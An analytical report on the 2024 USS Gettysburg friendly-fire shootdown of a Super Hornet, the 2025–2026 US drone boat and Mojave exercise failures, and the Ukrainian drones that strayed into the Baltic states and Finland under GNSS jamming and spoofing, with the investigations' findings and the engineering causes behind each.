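The Truman's aircraft set out at about 5 p.m. GMT to strike Houthi positions in Yemen, according to Air Force Times, which draws on a Navy investigation released in December 2025. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and the strike group reassigned some of its returning jets to air defence. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. His ship ran air defence for the whole group, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg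 Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it had taken no part in planning the strike. The air wing had also not sent its air defence plan to every unit.

As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Sailors on the Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, but a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker and a jet it had just refuelled were still on their way in.

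The cruiser fired at the tanker at 11:25 p.m. Zulu, early morning in the Red Sea. The tanker's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The ship fired at a second jet 92 seconds after the first launch, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second crew lit their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt their jet shake as the missile passed a plane length or two behind them. But the Associated Press says the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. Both accounts could be true if the ship cut off the missile's guidance late. The Gettysburg then targeted a third jet but held fire because somebody on board yelled "abort".

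At 11:25, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed that a supposed enemy missile now appeared as a track in blue, the colour for friendly forces. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold fire.

That delay mattered because the Navy uses "command by negation", under which the ship in charge of air defence acts on its own judgment unless the admiral or the battle watch captain overrules it. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes this arrangement in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The admiral had at most a minute and a half to stop the second shot. Investigators found that he should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during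 chaotic night*.

### What should have identified the jets

Link 16 is a radio network that ships and aircraft use to exchange data automatically. Each aircraft on it broadcasts its own position and identity in a message called PPLI (precise participant location and identification). Units also share their radar tracks, so a ship can see an aircraft that its own radar can't detect. To use a broadcast, the ship's computer has to match it to the right radar track. If the message is several seconds old and the sky is crowded, the software may attach the identity to the wrong object or to none.

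The Gettysburg's Link 16 had worked badly for weeks. On the night of the attack, it went down at about 6 p.m. and returned just after 9, more than two hours before the first launch, so the outage alone cannot explain the missing identities. Investigators also list a separate PPLI problem among the ship's deficiencies. About nine months before the Navy published its findings, Eyer offered two possible reasons for it: PPLI messages were getting stuck in the ship's command software, and the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at all. Both would have looked the same to the cruiser's crew.

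IFF failed intermittently and in several ways. Sometimes the display showed stale replies, or no replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode. At other times the software could not match replies to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a second network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. CEC might have identified the jets independently, but Eyer says that it was also down and that the ship had not reported the fault.

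Radar coverage also had gaps. The Gettysburg's crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar's beam can harm a helicopter at close range. They restored the coverage only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that uses a large radar to watch the airspace around a fleet, was overhead but was having trouble with its radar.

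The helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage for a few minutes, and it may also have caused the ship to lose the jet's identification, because an identity is attached to a track. When the radar loses an object for long enough, the track ends, and when the radar finds the object again, the software may open a new track with no history. Eyer's sources told him that an operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was cut. After the landing, the ship detected the same jet again, and someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile.

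Eyer writes that another operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that this report also got stuck in the command software. He says PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies and electronic warfare reports were all liable to get stuck there. He relied on unnamed sources, and the investigation supports him only on IFF and PPLI. If he is right about the rest, three apparently separate ways of recognising a friendly aircraft depended on one faulty program, which makes this a common-cause failure.

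Some of that sharing was deliberate. In 2014 DOT&E reported that the services were writing software to pass Mode 5 identities over Link 16, with improvements planned for both Patriot and Aegis. A ship whose own IFF is broken can then use an identification from another unit, but a fault in Link 16 can now also remove an IFF identity.

### From "unknown" to cruise missile

The two jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", which meant only that the system had no identity for them. A crew would normally look for more information, but the strike group was under attack, and Eyer says that its ships then had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly".

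The rule is harsh, but a ship has little time to respond to a cruise missile. One skimming the waves comes over the horizon at a distance of perhaps 30 kilometres and, at 250 metres per second, arrives two minutes later. It also sends no signal identifying it as a missile. That night the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The Gettysburg also fired at two US Navy jets that had been misidentified as cruise missiles.

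The one remaining automatic safeguard was a final IFF query, which Aegis sends before it launches a missile. According to Eyer, Aegis will not fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. This does not protect a friendly jet whose reply is lost. Engineers could not fix this by requiring a reply before the ship could fire, because an incoming missile would not reply and the ship could never shoot it down. Someone therefore has to know when IFF stops working.

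### Failures that gave no warning

Nobody at the consoles knew that Link 16 and IFF were not working. Air Force Times quotes investigators describing the problem as "expectation and false belief" that they were. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights, while the jets were returning. The incoming sailors did not know about the IFF malfunction.

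An aircraft's failure to reply to IFF or Link 16 is stronger evidence that it is hostile when the equipment works than when it is faulty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten tracks near the carrier are friendly and that enemy missiles never reply to either system. Suppose also that a friendly aircraft fails to answer IFF 2% of the time when IFF works and 50% of the time when it is faulty, and that Link 16 behaves the same way.

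| State of the equipment | Chance the track is friendly if IFF is silent | Chance it is friendly if IFF and Link 16 are both silent |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 15% | 0.4% |
| Both are faulty, with unrelated failures | 82% | 69% |
| Both are faulty and fail together | 82% | 82% |

A watch team that believes the first row is correct will be almost certain that it is looking at a missile. If the third row is correct, the same blank screen most likely means a friendly aircraft, and the second silence adds no information. The sailors could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if they reasoned correctly from what they had been told.

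This is why a network that fails without the crew noticing can be more dangerous than no network. The officers of Echo, the Patriot battery that held fire on fifteen supposed missiles in 2003, knew that they were cut off and had already stopped trusting their display. The Gettysburg's watch had no comparable reason for doubt. Knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent a mistake, since the battery that shot down the British Tornado also knew that its communications equipment had not arrived. But a crew that knows what is missing can at least ask by voice, wait a little longer or change its rules for firing, instead of carrying on as normal as an unaware crew would.

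Intermittent faults are particularly bad in this respect, because each recovery restores some of the crew's trust. Crew members report a dead display and get it repaired, or at least talk about it, but they dismiss faults in one that works most of the time and may not mention them at the handover to the next shift.

Several of the ship's sailors told investigators that IFF trouble had been frequent, and Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg work with other units. The affected functions included identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. But this information did not reach the people who needed it at 11:25.

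The Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Eyer says that the Navy's engineers had rushed out the ship's command software with faults that they did not disclose to the crew. He adds that shipping software with minor known faults is normal and usually sensible, because perfecting it would cost too much and take too long, but he does not consider these faults minor.

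A ship's crew can check for this kind of failure by querying aircraft they have already identified, such as the ship's own helicopter. If a friendly aircraft does not answer, the equipment may be faulty. Equipment with an intermittent fault might pass the test and fail a minute later, so the crew would have to repeat the test all night, or engineers would have to build it into the software.

### How the investigators divided the blame

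The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything available to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. He left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says the Navy did not fire him.

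Limited training with the strike group also contributed. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the attack, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea on 18 December. One official on the group's staff told investigators that he would have liked an exercise at sea longer than two days, with time to try another method when one did not work. Fatigue was also a factor, since some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours.

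U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) publicly attributes the shootdown to a lack of cohesion, training together and "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they see a mistake). Its summary of the shootdown does not mention IFF or Link 16.

Officials who briefed reporters put more of the blame on equipment. One said that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and extended "across the board". Another said that more than $55 million had been spent on correcting Aegis since the incident. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. If other ships had the same fault, another captain could have faced the same blank screen, and replacing this one did little to make the fleet safer.

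Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, which is the automation bias that Hawley found in Patriot crews. The criticism is fair if the crew could have known better. Investigators thought so, finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, and that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. Eyer's account makes that harder to accept in full, because a captain can see that IFF keeps dropping out without knowing that his software is losing messages. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, took some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group from the state of its equipment and its proficiency.

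In February 2024 a German warship in the same campaign also fired on a friendly aircraft, a US Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. In December 2026 the US military was investigating whether friendly fire had brought down an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz but had not confirmed a cause, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. A US official said that near misses between friendly forces were common there.

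### What would have changed without a human decision

If the Gettysburg had been set to fire automatically at any approaching track that had no friendly identity and gave no IFF reply, it would probably have attacked both jets, given the same faulty inputs. It would probably have attacked the third aircraft as well, since a person shouting saved that one. Taking the captain out of the decision would not have repaired any of the links that lost the jets' identities.

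It doesn't follow that people are the safer choice. The captain had the authority to refuse and still fired twice. Tiredness and the belief that all the jets had landed are human failings, and software could in principle do better on both. A program that logged when each source last worked could automatically discount a silent IFF, which the watch failed to do that night. But its designers would have to foresee that several sources might go silent for the same reason.

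Much of the best evidence that the jets were friendly was also unavailable to any program. Eyer says that a woman on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the aircraft was a friend, but not insistently enough to be heard over the noise. A sailor might have caught her words and hesitated, but an autonomous weapon could have used them only if its designers had given it a way to receive spoken warnings and a rule for when to act on them.

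## Drone boats and drones that failed in US field tests, 2025–2026

The Gettysburg's radar, radios and IFF were all aboard one ship with one crew, but the drone boats that the US Navy tested off California in 2025 combined hulls from some companies with control software from others. In May a group of them stopped moving. In June one capsized the boat that was towing it, and in July one ran into another. In 2026 the US Army took drones, radios and computers from dozens of suppliers into the Mojave Desert, where some of the equipment overheated.

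None of the three boat accidents involved an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. The boat in the June accident belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly, and the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The accidents arose from problems with commands, operating modes and the links between software programs, all of which an armed boat would also depend on. Accounts do not trace any of the accidents to a learned component.

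### How a boat can refuse a valid order

A drone boat has roughly three layers of control. The engine controller turns throttle and steering commands into motion. Above it, onboard autonomy software holds a course and avoids obstacles. At the top, command software on shore or on another vessel assigns tasks to many boats at once. A U.S. Navy fact file on one such boat, the GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), describes standard enclosures for communications and computing equipment, and autonomy software from both government and industry. This arrangement lets the Navy change software suppliers without buying new boats, but two companies may have to agree on the meaning of every message passed between layers.

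Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril, is command software of this type. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems Simultaneously Coordinated with Command and Control Software* (2024) describes an earlier Navy exercise in which engineers quickly connected seven uncrewed boats to Lattice through open APIs. Open APIs are published lists of the commands that one program will accept from another. An API fixes the form of a message, but writing down everything the sender and receiver each assume about it is much harder.

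A boat can fail to carry out an order correctly even when its software and the command software each pass their own tests. For example, the command software might order a boat to a point at speed 12. If the boat discards orders more than two seconds old and its clock is three seconds ahead, it will reject every order as stale. It may also reject the order because it accepts destinations only in autonomous mode and somebody has left it in manual. Or it may accept the order but read the speed as 12 knots when the sender meant 12 metres per second. It will then travel at about half the intended speed, and any other boat's plan that relies on its arrival time will also be wrong.

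In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, and military personnel worked through the night to tow them in, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which also draws on the Journal, says more than a dozen boats idled. Both figures could be right if 30 boats took part and only some stopped. Anduril described a software fault in several boats, which it fixed before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The public accounts do not identify the inputs or the layer that rejected them, so the clock and mode errors above are only possible explanations.

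The dozen boats that idled almost certainly shared a fault. If each of 30 boats had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of idling, the chance of exactly a dozen idling together would be less than one in ten quadrillion. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report, which the Journal saw, that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely.

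### The boat that ran while under tow

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing GARC drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. On one drone boat, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, the autonomy came on anyway. The software was programmed to keep the boat at least 80 metres from every other object. The fullest account of the incident is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

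The rule makes sense in open water, but this boat was tied to one of the objects it had to avoid. If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, no course could satisfy the rule, because the drone would pull the towboat along behind it and the towboat would still be too close. This feedback through the towline may explain part of the three-minute episode that followed. The drone sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The drone then turned and came back at speed, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. The captain of another towboat put his vessel between the drone and the man, and a third boat pulled him out.

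Manson writes that an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock meant to keep the drone boat out of autonomy mode. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy command responsible as saying that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy command did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent that message. The two accounts may describe the same event in different detail. But disabling the lock should only have allowed autonomy mode, not started it. Manson does not explain what started it, and says only that the mode had "somehow turned on".

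L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company, which matters more for liability than for safety. The system's designers had let one mistaken message from the dock remove the protection, and the software accepted that message as a valid command. The towboat captain, who was in the most danger, had no way to take control of the drone.

### Why stopping can endanger other boats

In July, during another Navy test, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and TRT World published its report. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* identifies the boats from their appearance, the stalled one as a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it as a BlackSea Technologies GARC.

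Stopping is the obvious response for a single boat that can no longer rely on its commands, because it cannot then run aground at speed and its operators have time to find the fault. But stopping leaves nearby boats less time to react. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15 metres a second, so one following 80 metres behind has roughly five seconds to detect the stopped boat and turn. If the following boat relies on position reports sent by radio, and the fault has also cut off those reports, it may still be steering according to the stopped boat's expected position. No public account explains why the GARC did not avoid the Corsair.

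A stopped boat drifts nearly two kilometres an hour in a one-knot current, and the boats that idled in May became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. A group of boats needs a shared plan for stopping, in which a boat that stops warns the others and they widen their spacing. The plan also has to work when the warning doesn't arrive, because a lost link is one of the most likely reasons for a boat to stop. An immediate stop is still sometimes right, and in June it would have saved the towboat. In war, an enemy who learned what kind of message makes the boats idle could halt a whole group without firing at it.

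A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. This is the most direct evidence that the interfaces were at fault, but it comes from one anonymous source. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

### Heat and ridges in the Mojave

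The Army's Project Convergence Capstone 6 exercise ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California. Between 8,500 and 10,000 soldiers, depending on the account, fought a mock war against a US regiment that played the enemy. The exercise mainly tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines data from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. NGC2 joins more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Lattice, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

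The air reached about 43°C during the Mojave exercise, according to a general quoted in Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, an Arabic summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) gives a peak of 50.5°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge, according to Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, which draws on the same Journal report. Some Starlink satellite internet terminals also overheated and carried less data.

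This was a common-cause failure with a physical cause. The Army had given NGC2 several ways to communicate, including private 5G, satellites and ground radio. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) presents this variety as a source of resilience, but whether the backups are independent depends on what has gone wrong. Variety helps against an enemy who jams one band of frequencies, but much less against heat if all the equipment sits in the same sun. A ridge can block a ground radio while leaving a satellite overhead in view.

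A partial failure can go unnoticed, as with the Gettysburg's intermittent faults. A slowed terminal still delivers messages, but late, so a map may show a vehicle where it was a minute ago. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers complained that some applications left out data they needed, but it does not link those gaps to the heat.

Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, told DefenseScoop (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026) that he had to keep it moving because it overheated the longer it stayed in the air. Overheating forced one Anduril drone to land. Hovering takes more power on such a hot day because air at 43°C is about 9 per cent thinner than at 15°C. The rotors need roughly 5 per cent more power to hold up the same weight, and the motors and battery give off more heat as they supply it. Hovering is the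 closest a drone comes to stopping, and here too it was not a safe state to wait in.

Other drones lost contact with their operators behind the hills. If the link needs a clear line of sight, a drone four kilometres from the antenna must fly at least 400 metres above it to clear a ridge that is one kilometre away and 100 metres higher than the antenna. Climbing uses battery power, which was already short because of the heat. Scouts sometimes carried the antenna uphill instead, although one admitted that this "might not be the smartest thing", apparently because the move could reveal their position. Simulated enemy jamming also disrupted the video until operators flew the drones above its range.

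According to the Journal, soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save batteries and avoid losing them. DefenseScoop reports that flights were also short because the drones had to share the sky with the division's other aircraft. So not every short flight was a technical failure.

The exercise tested autonomy less than its publicity suggested. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly home after losing their link, but soldiers identified the targets and decided which to strike. The military required a person to take an active part in each AI-enabled decision by the Bolt-M. Anduril said that the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed could confirm that their drones were on the network. The desert conditions tested the hardware thoroughly, but the exercise did much less to test any link between a drone's software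 and the shared battlefield picture.

### What worked in the desert

Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared picture of friendly and suspected enemy positions "really worked" and let his troops fire and manoeuvre faster. AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* reports his later figures of a 60 per cent increase in the volume of fire and less than four minutes to process each target. Military officials also told the Journal that data sharing had cut the time for planning missions and briefing units by two thirds, and that Starlink improved contact between soldiers and command posts when it was working.

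These numbers come from people who had spent months building or promoting the system, and the Army's evaluators told DefenseScoop that they had no results to share yet. There were also smaller successes. A lieutenant with one armoured vehicle left used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without showing himself. A Shadow drone kept its connection while the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies. The Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, flew day and night. Engineers could solve the heat problem, but doing so would add weight and expense.

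### Would testing the parts have found these faults?

Anduril responded to reports of its failures by arguing that tests are meant to produce failures. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote in November 2025, adding that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year. A spokesperson told Reuters that failures in testing were a "natural – and intentional" part of improving its systems. Anduril also argued that large integration events are the right place to find problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

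That argument is reasonable for faults that appear only when the parts operate together, but weak for faults that a simpler test would have shown earlier. The table gives a rough judgment of the simplest check that would probably have exposed each problem.

| Fault | Simplest check likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| Drone overheats while hovering | One drone hovering on a hot day |
| Satellite terminal slows down in the sun | One terminal in a heated chamber under lamps |
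| Servers overheat | A loaded vehicle with all its equipment running in the heat |
| Ridge cuts a drone's radio link | A calculation from a terrain map |
| Boats reject inputs and idle | The suppliers' programs connected on a bench ashore |
| Autonomy starts during a tow | A joint trial of every remote command on a moored boat |
| Moving boat hits a stalled one | A simulation of the group with one boat stopped |

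Component testing would have caught most of the desert failures. The Army also knew to expect the heat. Before the exercise, the exercise director told Breaking Defense (2026) that temperatures at the site had already reached 106°F (41°C). A brigadier general said afterwards that officials had known some limits of the commercial equipment in advance. They could not learn how soldiers would cope without testing in the field.

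The boat failures support Anduril's argument better, since nobody would have found those faults by testing a hull or a program alone. But engineers need not begin an integration test with 30 boats at sea. They can connect the programs ashore, send them late, repeated and contradictory commands, and then add boats a few at a time. A bench test would miss some problems, such as the effect of waves on a radio link, and would catch a rejected command only if someone thought to send it in the right configuration, but it would not put anyone in the water.

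Failures in joint tests can also lead to disputes over who was at fault. The Army kept the companies' staff out of the training area in the Mojave so that soldiers would have to manage alone, as in war. The suppliers afterwards blamed, with some reason, inexperienced soldiers and other companies' batteries and communications equipment, according to Kommersant's *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026), which summarises the Journal and Defense News. A spokesperson for the drone maker Teledyne FLIR said there had been very little time to train the operators, and he called one soldier's report of a 30-second delay "suspect". Such disputes should be settled by comparing soldiers' complaints with the systems' digital logs, as the Army's evaluators say they do.

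### What the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Army changed

After the June capsizing, the Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added procedures. Manson reports that the drone boats received a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode. She
 also reports that rival companies would start sharing safety lessons. The button is the best of these changes because a mistaken radio message cannot operate it. Sharing lessons addresses a weakness that the Patriot batteries had in 2003, when sites in the region did not share reports of false tracks.

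The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two unnamed people told Reuters. The unit declined to comment, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Four unnamed people said the Navy's office for buying drone boats was under review because of a series of setbacks. Pausing a contract may remove a faulty program, but it does not repair the interface, and the next supplier's software will have to pass messages through it too. No public account describes a change to how boats behave near one that has stopped.

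The boats improved, or at least the Navy came to trust them more. During the RIMPAC exercise in 2026, it used armed GARCs running Lattice to strike a retired warship, according to Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026). This supports Anduril's argument for using tests to find and fix failures, although the target could not jam radios or return fire.

In the Mojave, soldiers soaked T-shirts in iced water and laid them over the antennas. Ellis said this cooled some of them enough to function, but according to Kommersant's summary it did not save the equipment. The Army is weighing such workarounds against sturdier hardware. In Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), one general asked what soldiers could do "before we go spend quadruple the cost". The Army is also discussing cooling equipment for vehicles, and Kommersant reports that the Pentagon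 will tell suppliers to deal first with heat, moisture and power consumption. A wet shirt may well be sensible for a terminal beside a command post, but not for a drone several kilometres beyond a ridge, where nobody is nearby to apply it.

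## Ukrainian strike drones that flew into the Baltic states and Finland, 2026

In 2026, dozens of Ukrainian long-range drones launched at oil ports and other targets in north-western Russia flew into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, all of which support Ukraine. The main suspected cause is interference with satellite navigation, which uses signals from satellites such as GPS or Galileo to determine position. Ukraine's drones face real Russian jammers, whereas in the Mojave a US regiment playing the enemy operated the jammers, and drones that went astray came down on Army land.

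Based on public information, these drones were not autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here. People chose each drone's target and programmed its route before launch, and the drone flew that route. Accounts of the incidents mention no learned component.

### From the Auvere chimney to 39 entries

On the night of 23 March, a drone that had flown over Belarus came down in the Varėna district of south-eastern Lithuania, after a Ukrainian attack on the Russian oil port of Primorsk. Early on 25 March, another exploded in Latvia's Krāslava region, about ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 a.m., a third hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times reports that nobody was hurt and the plant's output did not change.

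Two more drones crashed in south-eastern Finland on 29 March, and the Finns eventually found four, all carrying explosives. *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that one was a Chaika, a cheap decoy of the kind Ukraine sends to use up Russian air defence missiles. The Finnish Air Force had identified it as an An-196 Liutyi, a strike drone about twice the size (DroneXL, 2026). The pilot of a Finnish F/A-18 had misidentified it because the jet was passing too fast and too low for the pilot to judge the drone's size against the trees.

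On 7 May three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, where two crashed and the third flew out again, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Firefighters found four damaged tanks, all empty, at an oil depot in Rēzekne. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, said that her defence minister had lost her trust, and he resigned three days later (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). On 14 May Siliņa announced that she would resign too. The drones were only part of the reason, since The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) also describes deep tensions over security within her coalition.

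A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May, the first time a NATO jet had done so there. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says that the drone was probably Ukrainian, that the pilots identified it by eye before firing, and that Russia was jamming and spoofing GPS heavily at the time. French jets shot down another over Latvia in June, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026). Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night on 11 November, and that one of the alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

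Estonia has published the most complete count. In early December its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days in 2026, and that six had fallen there, including the one the F-16 destroyed. Most of the others stayed for only minutes. Herem compared these figures with the "thousands" of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia in the same period, according to ERR's *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one in fifty entered Estonia and at most three in a thousand fell there.

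Those rates are rough because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so some entries probably went unrecorded. The number launched also includes drones that Russia shot down before they could stray. On 1 September, for example, one drone entered Estonia on a night when Russia reportedly intercepted 38 over the neighbouring Leningrad region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. The rates also leave out drones that reached Latvia, Lithuania or Finland instead.

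A weapon that goes astray once in fifty flights may be reliable enough for the side launching it, but predictability matters more to people living near the border. According to Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*, Finland's military intelligence chief had warned that jamming could divert drones into his country. The general risk was therefore foreseeable, but nobody could say which drone would stray or where it would go next. The commander of Estonia's air force called the behaviour of the drone that crossed on 1 September unpredictable, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia issues alerts after drones approach and cross border* (2026). Another drone had turned towards the city of Narva that night and then turned back.

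### How a false position becomes a wrong course

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, as the Finnish communications agency Traficom explains in *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*. A transmitter on the ground can therefore jam them by drowning them out with noise, or spoof them by imitating them. Civilian signals follow a published format, so a simple receiver may accept an imitation.

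Suppose a drone is flying due north along its planned line when a spoofer shifts its apparent position 30 kilometres to the east.

1. The receiver accepts the imitation signals and reports a position 30 kilometres east of the true one.
2. The navigation software compares this position with the planned line and computes an error of 30 kilometres, although the drone is exactly where it should be.
3. The autopilot turns west to remove the error.
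4. The reported position moves back towards the line as the drone flies away from it. When the software shows no error, the drone is 30 kilometres too far west.
5. At the end of the route the drone dives on the right coordinates, as it calculates them, and hits the ground 30 kilometres west of its target.

Let x be the drone's true distance east of its line and s the false shift. The receiver reports x + s, and the autopilot steers until x + s = 0, which leaves the drone at x = −s. A more precise autopilot would only follow the false position more exactly. Only the receiver has gone wrong, but every later stage uses the position it reports, including any check that the drone is inside its permitted area.

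Some spoofers make every receiver in range report the same fixed, false location. If that location is south-east of a drone's target, the drone will keep flying north-west because its reported position never gets any closer to the target. It could cross a border this way without anyone aiming it there.

If the drone leaves the spoofed area, the receiver may pick up the real satellite signals again, and the autopilot will then steer back towards the route. This could explain some of the incursions that lasted only minutes, but so could a route programmed too close to the border.

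### What happens when the signal disappears

Jamming leaves the drone without a satellite position, and it has to estimate its own movement. Inertial sensors do this by measuring acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance, so a small constant error in the sensor keeps growing. Over the first several minutes the error in position is about

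e = ½ b t²

where b is the sensor's error in acceleration and t is the time since the last good position. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the estimate is off by 450 metres after five minutes and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

Some of the Russian targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and a heading error takes a drone further off course the longer it flies. Over 1,000 kilometres, a constant error of one degree puts the drone about 17 kilometres to the side (1,000 × sin 1°). If the error grows steadily from zero to one degree during the flight, the drone misses by about half as much. An error of one degree would not have taken a drone from Ust-Luga to Auvere, 50 kilometres away. If that whole distance lay across the drone's path, the error would have had to be nearly three degrees from the start.

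Wind makes this worse. A cheap drone that loses its satellite signal may estimate its progress from its compass and airspeed, neither of which measures the wind. A crosswind of 10 metres per second carries such a drone 36 kilometres off course in an hour. With a satellite position, the autopilot would detect the drift and correct it.

In September, the Finnish police and border guard concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather had together thrown all four drones off course, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* reports that the wind was blowing almost from the south, towards Finland.

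### Did Russia send them there?

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said after the Rēzekne strike that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting" the drones. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. But Sybiha's government had launched the drones and had just apologised for them, so it had an obvious interest in seeing Russia blamed.

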